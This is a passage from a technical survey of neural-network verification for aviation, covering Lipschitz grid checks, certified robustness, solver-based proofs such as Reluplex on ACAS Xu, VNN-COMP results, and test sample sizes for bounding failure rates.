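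*Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) turned this problem back into a comparison with a table by laying the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of the sensor readings. In the patent's example, that state consists of two attitude angles, the fuel surface height, the fuel temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. These five quantities can vary independently, so their ranges do form a box.

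For each state x, a simulation calculates the true fuel mass φ(x) and the readings ψ(x) that the sensors should give. Engineers feed the simulated readings to the network and compare its output, f(ψ(x)), with φ(x). They can apply the grid method to the sensor model and network together, because the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their Lipschitz constants.

Engineers must also widen the error limits to allow for noise in the readings. If the noise never exceeds ζ in size, it can shift the output by at most Kζ, where K is the network's own constant. With K = 4 and noise of up to 0.05, for example, the limits widen by 0.2 in each direction. A finer grid does not reduce this amount.

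The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the sensor model is wrong, a network trained on it will be wrong too, and the bounds will not reveal the error. Zakrzewski suggested raising the noise limit until it covered any difference between simulated and real readings. He also accepted that an authority might have to certify the simulation and the physical sensors along with the network.

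### Why a grid does not work for images

The cost of the grid depends on how many quantities it has to cover, because engineers multiply together the number of test points along each axis. With 20 points per axis, the totals are:

| Inputs | Network evaluations | Time at a million evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | less than 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 seconds |
| 8 | about 26 billion | about 7 hours |
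| 256 (a 16 × 16 grey image) | 20²⁵⁶, or about 10³³³ | about 10³²⁷ seconds |

A grid would have been practical for NASA's subnetworks, which had at most five inputs each. It is infeasible even for a 16 × 16 grey image, which has 256 inputs and is far smaller than anything a landing system would use.

The bounds also become looser as inputs are added, because points inside a cell lie further from its corners on average. With the same spacing and the same K, the margin KD is about three times as wide for five inputs as for one, and about four times as wide for eight. Networks with more inputs therefore need a finer grid, and refining the grid also adds more test points for them. Zakrzewski also worked on random sampling, which avoids this growth but gives a statistical result, not a certain one.

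Images also lack a reference function, a separate problem that faster computers would not solve. If a computer could evaluate all 20²⁵⁶ images, engineers could bound the network's output but not its error, because nearly all of those images would be visual noise with no correct answer. A task with few inputs, such as correcting for unforeseen damage to an aircraft, can also lack a reference function.

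Zakrzewski's approach to noisy sensors seems to avoid both problems, but a grid with 20 points per axis would leave the test views too far apart. Only six numbers describe a camera's position and orientation, and a simulator can supply the correct answer for each view. The grid would require 64 million images, which would take a lot of computation but is possible. In the landing conditions that Bougacha and colleagues defined, the permitted sideways range at 6 kilometres is about 630 metres, so 20 test positions would be about 33 metres apart. At nearly 7 metres per pixel, the runway would move almost five pixels between neighbouring views. Pixels at its edges could switch from grass to tarmac and back, which makes the Lipschitz constant of the camera model very large and the bounds between test views very wide.

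The noise allowance would also be a problem, because it would have to cover every difference between a simulated image and a real one, whether engineers wrote the simulator by hand or used a learned camera model.

### Certificates around single images

For image networks, researchers have kept one part of the method, the use of a Lipschitz constant to draw conclusions about inputs near a tested one. They calculate a distance around each tested image within which the network's answer is proven to stay the same, a property called local robustness, instead of trying to cover every possible image.

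An image classifier gives each possible class a score and chooses the class with the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, give the safe distance as

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4 and L is 1, no change to the image smaller than about 0.35 can alter the answer. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states the rule for other measures of distance as well.

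This calculation takes a single run of the network, but it needs a good value for L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit that is usually far too high. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a limit of 1,024, even if no real input causes all ten to do so. The actual sensitivity of an ordinary network may also be very high. Brau and colleagues show one image for which a standard 56-layer network had a score margin of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero.

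The usual solution is to design every layer so that it cannot enlarge a difference, which gives each layer, and therefore the whole network, a constant of at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. For the same image, a network with a constant of 1 had a certified distance of about 0.24. Engineers also have to train such a network to keep its scores well apart, because otherwise the certified distances are correct but close to zero.

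This constraint rules out some common components. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. They therefore replaced convolution with shifts and used orthogonal matrices for the rest of the computation. Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, are harder to adapt. According to Brau and colleagues, ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

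Hu and colleagues report the best results so far on several standard tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, their network classified 92.7% of the test images correctly, and 81.7% were both correct and certified against changes up to a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with 2 billion weights was correct on 57.0% and both correct and certified on 41.2% at the same distance. For a version trained for a distance of 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers without this constraint are much more accurate.

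These distances are small compared with the changes that a landing camera encounters. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness step out of 255 is imperceptible but gives a distance of about 1.5. A shadow that darkens a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by a tenth of the full brightness range gives about 1.7. A certificate at a distance of 1 does not cover either change, although the network's answer might still stay the same.

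A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate proves only that it stays wrong for similar images. Certified accuracy does measure correctness, but it requires labeled test images, and a camera image in flight has no label. Zakrzewski's error bound was stronger because he could compare the network with a trusted table.

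Other perception tasks can use the same principle. Brau and colleagues describe recent work on networks that label every pixel of a medical image. For a network that locates runway corners, the Lipschitz constant would limit how far a small change in the image could move a predicted corner. Solver-based proofs can give tighter bounds for a particular network, but they take much more computation.

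### Rounding errors

The proofs behind both the grid method and the newer certificates assume exact real-number arithmetic. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so almost every operation involves rounding.

In NASA's 2002 guide, Mackall and colleagues warned that rounding errors can be particularly large in subtraction and division, and that in principle engineers should examine each place where an algorithm subtracts or divides. They also advised checking the accuracy of built-in functions. One contributor had problems with the mathematical functions on a small Lego computer. They were mainly concerned about training, where the difference between two large and nearly equal numbers can round to zero and make the software stop too early.

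Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that rounding can also produce false certificates. He examined a formally verified program that computes certificates in exact arithmetic. For three ordinarily trained image networks, he found pairs of inputs that broke the certificates, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.14 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

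The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker could alter the weights. In a network that reads handwritten digits, he added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. With exact numbers, the two changes almost entirely cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In floating-point arithmetic, subtracting such large numbers leaves rounding errors, the kind of cancellation the NASA guide described. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to networks for clothing images and for CIFAR-10 produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

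Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a normally trained network but a serious one if engineers cannot trust the source of its weights. Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error for all inputs within the certified distance. A larger Lipschitz constant would not cover this error, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His program issues a certificate only if the gap between the scores is large enough to cover both the rounding error and the effect of changing the image. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the certificates he had shown to be false. The extra requirement reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where he recovered most of the loss by measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment.

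The value of L can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues explain that a common algorithm for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. If engineers stop it early, L is too small and the certified distance is too large. They also note that Hu and colleagues use low-precision arithmetic to keep training computationally practical, so whether the constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

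Murray's program does not yet cover the image networks with the best certified results. It handles only dense networks, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and his theory requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding. That condition excludes the hyperbolic tangent, which NASA used in its flight networks.

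## Formal proofs with solvers, from collision avoidance to images

A Lipschitz constant sums up a whole network in one number, so the bounds it gives are often loose. Solver-based proofs instead treat each neuron separately. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of mathematical constraints, and engineers use it to look for an input that breaks a stated rule. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the permitted range.

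### From neurons to constraints

Researchers developed most of these methods for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. This neuron computes the usual weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It is active when z is positive, passing z on unchanged, and inactive when z is negative, outputting 0. The function's graph has two straight pieces, unlike the smooth curve in NASA's flight networks.

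A network of ReLUs translates into four kinds of constraint:

- Each input has a lower and an upper limit.
- Each weighted sum is a linear equation.
- Each neuron with sum z and output y is either active (z ≥ 0 and y = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).
- The output breaks the rule. To prove that an output never exceeds 1.5, for example, engineers add the constraint that it does.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could usually settle the question quickly if there were no either-or conditions. A solver can remove one of these conditions by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. In the worst case, a network with 300 neurons requires checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

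Many tools write the choice as a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on Airbus's work, shows this encoding, which in full is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ),

where l and u are lower and upper limits on z. Setting δ to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces y to equal 0.

The limits l and u can also make a split unnecessary, because the neuron is always active if l is above 0 and always inactive if u is below 0. Bound propagation calculates these limits by following the input ranges through the network layer by layer.

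### A two-neuron example

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two neurons:

y₁ = max(0, x), y₂ = max(0, −x), output = y₁ + y₂.

The output is the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Interval bounds are the simplest to calculate. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds do not prove the rule because the upper limit is too high. It allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

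The proof splits on whether the first neuron is active. If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1, so the second neuron is inactive and the output is at most 1. If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, and the second neuron outputs at most 1. The split fixes the state of both neurons, so there are two cases to check instead of four.

Better bounds avoid even this split. When z can range from a negative l to a positive u, the neuron's output never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

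y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here that means y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x, so the output is at most 1.

The widely used CROWN method carries straight-line bounds of this kind through a whole network. In the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) explains that such bounds become looser as the input range grows, so engineers may have to cut the range into smaller pieces. The best current tools calculate bounds first, split only where the bounds are inconclusive, and then calculate new bounds for each part. A method that uses bounds alone may fail to prove a true rule. An exact method that also splits will eventually find a proof or a counterexample, but this may take too long to be useful.

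### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Pulina and Tacchella published an early form of this approach in 2010, for networks with smooth activation functions. They approximated each function with straight pieces and passed the result to a general-purpose solver. The approximation allowed some outputs that the real network could not produce, so a counterexample could be false. When that happened, they refined the approximation and tried again. Katz and colleagues report that the technique could handle only networks with no more than 20 hidden neurons.

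Reluplex, whose name combines ReLU and simplex, made it practical to verify much larger networks. It lets a neuron's sum and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the mismatch, and splits on that neuron only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds, which often fixed all the remaining neurons after it had split on about 10% of them. On eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

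Katz and colleagues developed it to check a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers were concerned that certified avionics hardware would not have enough memory for it. They trained 45 networks to replace it, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. The time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and the previous instruction determine which network to use, and that network takes five inputs:

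- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction to it
- its heading relative to the drone's own
- the drone's speed
- the other aircraft's speed.

The network scores five instructions: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, and strong right turn. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The first limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on the other four. Two further properties ruled out "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was directly ahead, and the solver proved both for all 42 networks tested. It disproved another property by finding an input for which one network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and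 the team planned to retrain the network.

The second property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction. Writing the right rule therefore took more than one attempt, even though the inputs were physical quantities.

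Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof translates a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks for a choice of true and false values that makes at least one of three options true in every clause of a list. One neuron can represent a clause:

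1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows a method that solves every 3-SAT problem quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

ACAS Xu has the features that made NASA's early networks checkable. Its inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, so engineers can state a rule such as "if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, turn hard right". The original table also serves as a reference function, and comparison with it confirmed that the solver had found a real fault. However, the proofs cover only single instructions and do not show that aircraft following them will stay apart.

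### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting on a graphics processor. For each question, a tool could prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. The winner's results on some of the tasks were:

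| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
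| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2017, runs on some of the same questions took days or never finished.

The VGG-16 result shows that size alone no longer prevents a proof. However, some of its questions allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons fixed and little for the solver to compute. The traffic sign networks have about a hundredth as many parameters, yet no tool produced a proof for any of their questions. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, and most of the questions had a counterexample, so no proof was possible for them.

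The figures are a better measure of the tools than of the networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the photograph tasks and left out cases that a simple method could already settle, so the share of cases proved robust is not an estimate of how often a network is robust.

Eight of the 13 tools also made errors in the main part of the competition, either giving an incorrect answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner and more than any other tool. But ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the vision transformer task contained few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no wrong answers in the main part, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. An engineer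 who relied on any of these tools for certification would also have to show that the tool was correct.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Most of the image tasks concern adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. The corresponding property is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x, within a radius ε, if

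f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i.

Each pixel value may change by up to ε, independently of the others, whereas the certificates in the previous section limited the combined change. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The vision transformer questions used ε = 1/255.

Local robustness became popular because it avoids having to define what an image shows. In their survey *Formal methods and software engineering for DL*, Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019) point out that Reluplex had a well-defined safety specification, whereas image recognition has none. Nobody can write a formula that defines which images contain a runway, but engineers can take one image that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same answer for all images close to it.

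### Results for aircraft camera networks

Boeing's object detection network shows how small "nearby" can be. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, examined a convolutional network with about 100,000 neurons that labels an object as a vehicle or a person, or reports it as something new. Its colour images have 255 × 255 pixels. They chose 20 images that the network had classified correctly and gave the solver two hours for each question:

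| Radius ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first two radii are smaller than one brightness step, whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, so an ordinary 8-bit camera could not record any of the altered images for which the solver proved robustness. At the largest radius, about two and a half steps on the 0-to-1 scale, the solver did not prove robustness in any case, and one counterexample made the network report a vehicle as an unknown object.

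The same team also checked a Boeing network that decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because another vehicle is in the way. Its eight inputs describe the position, heading and speed of each vehicle. Each check took less than a second. At the largest radius, 1.5, the network was robust at all 50 safe situations tested and at 45 of the 50 that led to a collision.

A landing system also has to estimate the aircraft's position, which a yes-or-no label can't provide. Boeing supported *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), which covers both networks that find fixed points on an object and the position and orientation calculated from those points. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) replaces separate limits on each point with joint limits.

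The runway geometry from LARD 2.0 shows why it matters to limit the corners' errors jointly. At 6 kilometres, a 45-metre runway is about 6.7 pixels wide. A separate limit of one pixel per corner allows both edges to move one pixel to the left, which changes the estimated sideways position by about 7 metres. It also allows each edge to move one pixel outwards, which makes the runway look 8.7 pixels wide. A system that judged distance by width alone would then place the aircraft only 4.6 kilometres away.

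For runway detectors, *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates how low the overlap between the predicted and true boxes can fall when the image changes. On an approach from the LARD dataset, a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed overlap to as little as 0.34, below the 0.5 that usually counts as a detection. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that change is about half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The real overlap may have been higher, because CROWN's bounds allow for outputs that the network never produces. The detector was a toy model, and it was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. *VerifIoU* also mentions a 2023 study by Kouvaros and others of networks that mark the runway's pixels for position estimation. That study checked the networks against random noise and changes in brightness and contrast.

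### Results for networks with physical inputs

In the best-known study by a regulator, EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated how formal methods could support learning assurance, the activities meant to show that a trained model and its data are fit for their purpose. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents the outcome as applicable to machine learning in general, with particular attention to neural networks. Its practical example, according to a presentation by Cofer (2023), was estimating the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, a task that did not use a camera.

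Collins also supplied VNN-COMP with three convolutional networks that perform this task from a series of sensor measurements. In the robustness questions, 2 to 16 of the inputs could vary by 5% to 40%. In others, the estimate had to move in the right direction when certain readings changed, or stay within a given range under given conditions. The winner proved the property in 45 of the 62 questions and found counterexamples in the other 17. Six other tools also answered all 62.

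Airbus has a similar problem with networks that replace slow simulations of the stress on aircraft parts. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied these in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. The networks take 216 loads and predict 81 stresses, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons each. Boeing's camera images provide about 900 times as many inputs, though the team calls its own problem high-dimensional.

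Structural experts required that when every load changes by up to 5%, each predicted stress change by no more than 5%, or by no more than 1 unit if its original value is 10 or less. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling, which could not cover the many combinations of load changes. Ducoffe and colleagues first searched for adversarial examples, then applied CROWN to the points where they found none, and finally ran an exact solver on any points still undecided.

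About 45% of 1,000 test points broke the rule, according to Ducoffe. The first step found all of these violations and left only a few points for the exact solver. The networks were early research versions, and Airbus used the results to improve their training. Local robustness is a sensible requirement here because similar loads should produce similar stresses, and engineers know what a 5% change in load means.

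### Whether local robustness is a safety property

Local robustness addresses a real weakness. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes instability under small changes as a major way learned models fail, and notes that changes to individual pixels can represent realistic sensor noise. EASA includes stability among the properties to check after training. Counterexamples are also useful because engineers can add them to the training data.

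A network can be robust without being accurate. For example, one that answers "no runway" to every image would be perfectly robust. Boeing's detector had an overall error rate of about 30%, but its robustness tests used only 20 images, all of which it had classified correctly. Proving it robust on all 20 would not have shown how it performed on other images.

A robust answer may be wrong, because the correct answer sometimes changes with the input. In Boeing's landing example, Kouvaros and colleagues suspected that some apparent robustness failures were correct answers. Changing the position or speed of the other vehicle can turn a collision into a safe landing. Images have the same problem at large radii, since altering enough pixels can remove the runway.

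Pixel distance is also a poor description of weather. Take a thin, even haze that mixes 90% of the original image with 10% of a light grey of brightness 0.8. A dark pixel with a value of 0.2 becomes

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

That change of 0.06 is about 15 brightness steps, or six times the largest radius in Boeing's tests. A radius of 0.06 would include the haze, but also many speckled patterns that no weather could produce. A network may fail on one of those patterns and still handle haze well. Glare can turn a black pixel white, so covering it would require a radius of 1. That radius includes every possible image, so no useful classifier could pass.

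### Brightness, blur and camera movement

One reply is to describe the physical change itself and let the solver vary only that. For brightness, the altered image is x + b, where the same number b is added to every pixel. Contrast multiplies every pixel by one number. Blur can have a similar form:

x(t) = (1 − t) × sharp image + t × blurred image,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Engineers can place this formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The solver then has one input instead of 150,000, so cutting its range into many small pieces is cheap. Even a grid like Zakrzewski's might become practical.

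Each formula covers only the change it describes. Real fog, for instance, hides the far end of a runway more than the near end, so a single value of t for the whole image is inaccurate. A better formula would need the distance to every point in the scene. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* raises this objection to two earlier methods, Semantify-NN and Tiler, which it says require either changes to the training process or a full model of how the image forms.

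Rotation and movement are harder to express because each pixel takes its new value from a different part of the scene. One VNN-COMP task, MetaRoom, uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take while the camera moves. The winner answered 99 of the 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.00025 degrees of rotation or 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, a distance that an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers in about a seventh of a microsecond. Treating the pixels separately also lets the solver combine values that never occur together, and this problem grows with larger movements. None of the image tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe covers fog, glare or blur.

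Another approach puts a model of the camera in front of the network. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) argue that the lack of a mathematical link between an aircraft's position and its camera image is a central obstacle to verifying automatic landing. They added this link to the network, producing a larger network that let them use existing solvers to check properties of the landing. Zakrzewski had done much the same for fuel gauges by combining a sensor model with the network that read the sensors.

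The camera model can itself be a neural network. In one task from Ladner and colleagues, a generator turns two position values and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image for a taxiing controller. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. In another task, a generator slants (shears) handwritten digits, and six tools answered all 72 questions.

These proofs cover far larger changes in appearance than a fixed pixel radius does, but only for images that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce images with wet tarmac or low sun, the proof does not apply to those conditions. Engineers would have to show separately that the generator's images include what a real camera would record, and they have no formula for that either.

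## Sample sizes and failure rates

Engineers cannot describe every real camera image to a solver, but they can use a sample of images to draw statistical conclusions about the rest. They need to know how many examples to train on and how many tests the trained network must pass before they can put an upper limit on its failure rate.

### The weights-over-error rule

NASA's 2002 guide has a rule for training. Mackall and colleagues relate the number of training records N to the number of weights W and the allowed error e:

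N ≥ W/e.

The scanned guide appears to print the inequality backwards, but its worked example shows the intended direction. For an error of 1%, N should be 100 times the number of weights.

A network with five inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output has 141 weights, counting one constant per neuron. By this rule it needs 14,100 records, which is within the 500 to 100,000 that NASA planned for each of its training sets. An image network with 25 million weights, a common size, would need 2.5 billion labelled images, while the LARD 2.0 runway dataset has about 110,000.

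Mackall and colleagues give no source for the rule, but it has the same form as a 1989 result by Eric Baum and David Haussler in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well trained models perform on new examples. The result applies to networks that sort inputs into two classes. If such a network correctly classifies nearly all of its training examples, and the number of examples is on the order of W/e times a logarithm, it will very probably misclassify at most a fraction e of new examples from the same source.

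NASA's version drops the logarithm and applies the formula to a different kind of problem. In the theorem, e is the share of new examples the network gets wrong, but a coefficient network is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so its engineers care about the size of each error. The theorem also assumes random training examples, while NASA's examples came from a regular table. The rule is therefore a rough guide even for the small networks it was meant for.

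### Why deep networks need fewer images

Baum and Haussler's result has to hold for every possible source of examples and every set of weights that fits the training data, including weights that merely memorise it. Large networks can memorise their training data, as Zhang and others showed in 2017 by training image networks to reproduce randomly assigned labels.

With correct labels, training usually finds patterns that also occur in new images. Convolution helps because it applies the same filter everywhere, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately at each position. Engineers can often compress a trained network without losing much accuracy, which suggests that it uses only part of its capacity. No complete theory yet predicts how many images a given network needs.

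They express what they can prove as a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a network's error on the data that engineers have and its average error on new data. A typical bound has the form

probability(error on new data − measured error < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the permitted gap and δ is the chance that the sample was misleading.

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined such bounds in a joint report in 2020. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) examined them again in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, for a landing system that Daedalean tested in flight with the US Federal Aviation Administration. They explain that classical bounds, which depend on the complexity of the network, are usually uninformative for deep networks because the permitted gap can exceed the largest possible error. Newer bounds that take compression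 into account are still weak. One from 2019 guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% on ImageNet for a network that scored 65%.

Balduzzi and colleagues therefore relied on separate test data. Their system estimates its own typical error for each image, and they divided the actual error by that estimate. If the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average over n independent test images differs from the true average by at most

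5.73σ/√n,

except with a probability of one in 100 million. They assumed that σ was below 5. The gap is then at most 0.29 for 10,000 images and 0.029 for a million.

This is much tighter than a complexity bound, but it limits only the average error, in which an error of 50 metres to the left cancels one of 50 metres to the right. Engineers could use the normal curve to estimate how often large errors occur; it puts errors beyond six standard deviations at about two in a billion cases. However, Balduzzi and colleagues found that their errors departed from the normal curve mainly at its extremes, where a dangerous landing error would lie.

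### From grids to random test points

A more direct approach is to count failures. Zakrzewski turned to it because his grids grew too fast with the number of inputs to cover more than a few. Some aerospace networks have many more because they take several past values of each sensor signal as separate inputs.

Zakrzewski's *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004) replaced the grid with random test points. A patent application from the same year, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, contains the full calculation. Engineers choose a probability distribution over the permitted inputs and draw points from it independently. At each point they compare the network with the reference function and count a failure if the difference exceeds the allowed limits.

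Suppose that the network fails on a fraction p of inputs. One random test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so M independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. Engineers want to rule out a failure rate of ε or more. They need enough tests that a network this bad would pass them all with a probability of at most δ:

(1 − ε)ᴹ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

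For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. The number of tests is therefore about three divided by the failure rate. A general formula that allows for any number of observed failures, the Chernoff bound, requires far more:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests if none fails | Tests under the general formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
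| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The general formula has to cover networks that fail half the time, whose failure rates are the hardest to estimate. Zakrzewski could ignore those cases because a network with many failures would not pass anyway.

Raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a billion requires only seven times as many tests, whereas reducing the failure rate ε by the same factor requires 50 million times as many. With both δ and ε at one in a billion, Zakrzewski needed about 20 billion tests. At a microsecond each, they would take less than six hours.

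### What a clean test means

A 95% confidence level means that a network with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To calculate that probability, engineers must state how likely they thought each failure rate was before the test.

Zakrzewski calculated the probability of failure by assuming that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M tests without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is then 1/(M + 2), or about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 tests. This assumption is cautious because it treats a network that fails 95% of the time as just as likely as one that fails 5% of the time. Engineers could start from a more favourable assumption, but he warns that if they rule out high failure rates at the outset, no test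 result can change their conclusion.

They must also choose the network and the error limits before looking at the results. A network that fails once in 1,000 inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If a team tries 20 equally poor versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team reuses the same test images, developers can also adjust the network to suit those images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second EASA and Daedalean report, warns that evaluating several models on one test set without controls can invalidate the guarantees.

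### Why the formula also works for images

The number of random tests needed does not depend on the number of inputs or weights. Zakrzewski notes that a network with 200 inputs needs the same number of tests as one with two. The same is true of a camera network with 150,528 inputs. By the weights-over-error rule, training an image network with 25 million weights would require 2.5 billion images, but 3,000 independent tests without a failure are enough to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 images.

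Computing time is manageable too. The corner-finding networks process up to 60 images a second on a laptop. At that speed, three billion images would take about 19 months, but engineers could divide the work among many computers.

The labels are harder to obtain. The method still relies on a reference function to supply them. Without one, each real photograph needs a measured camera position or a person to mark the runway.

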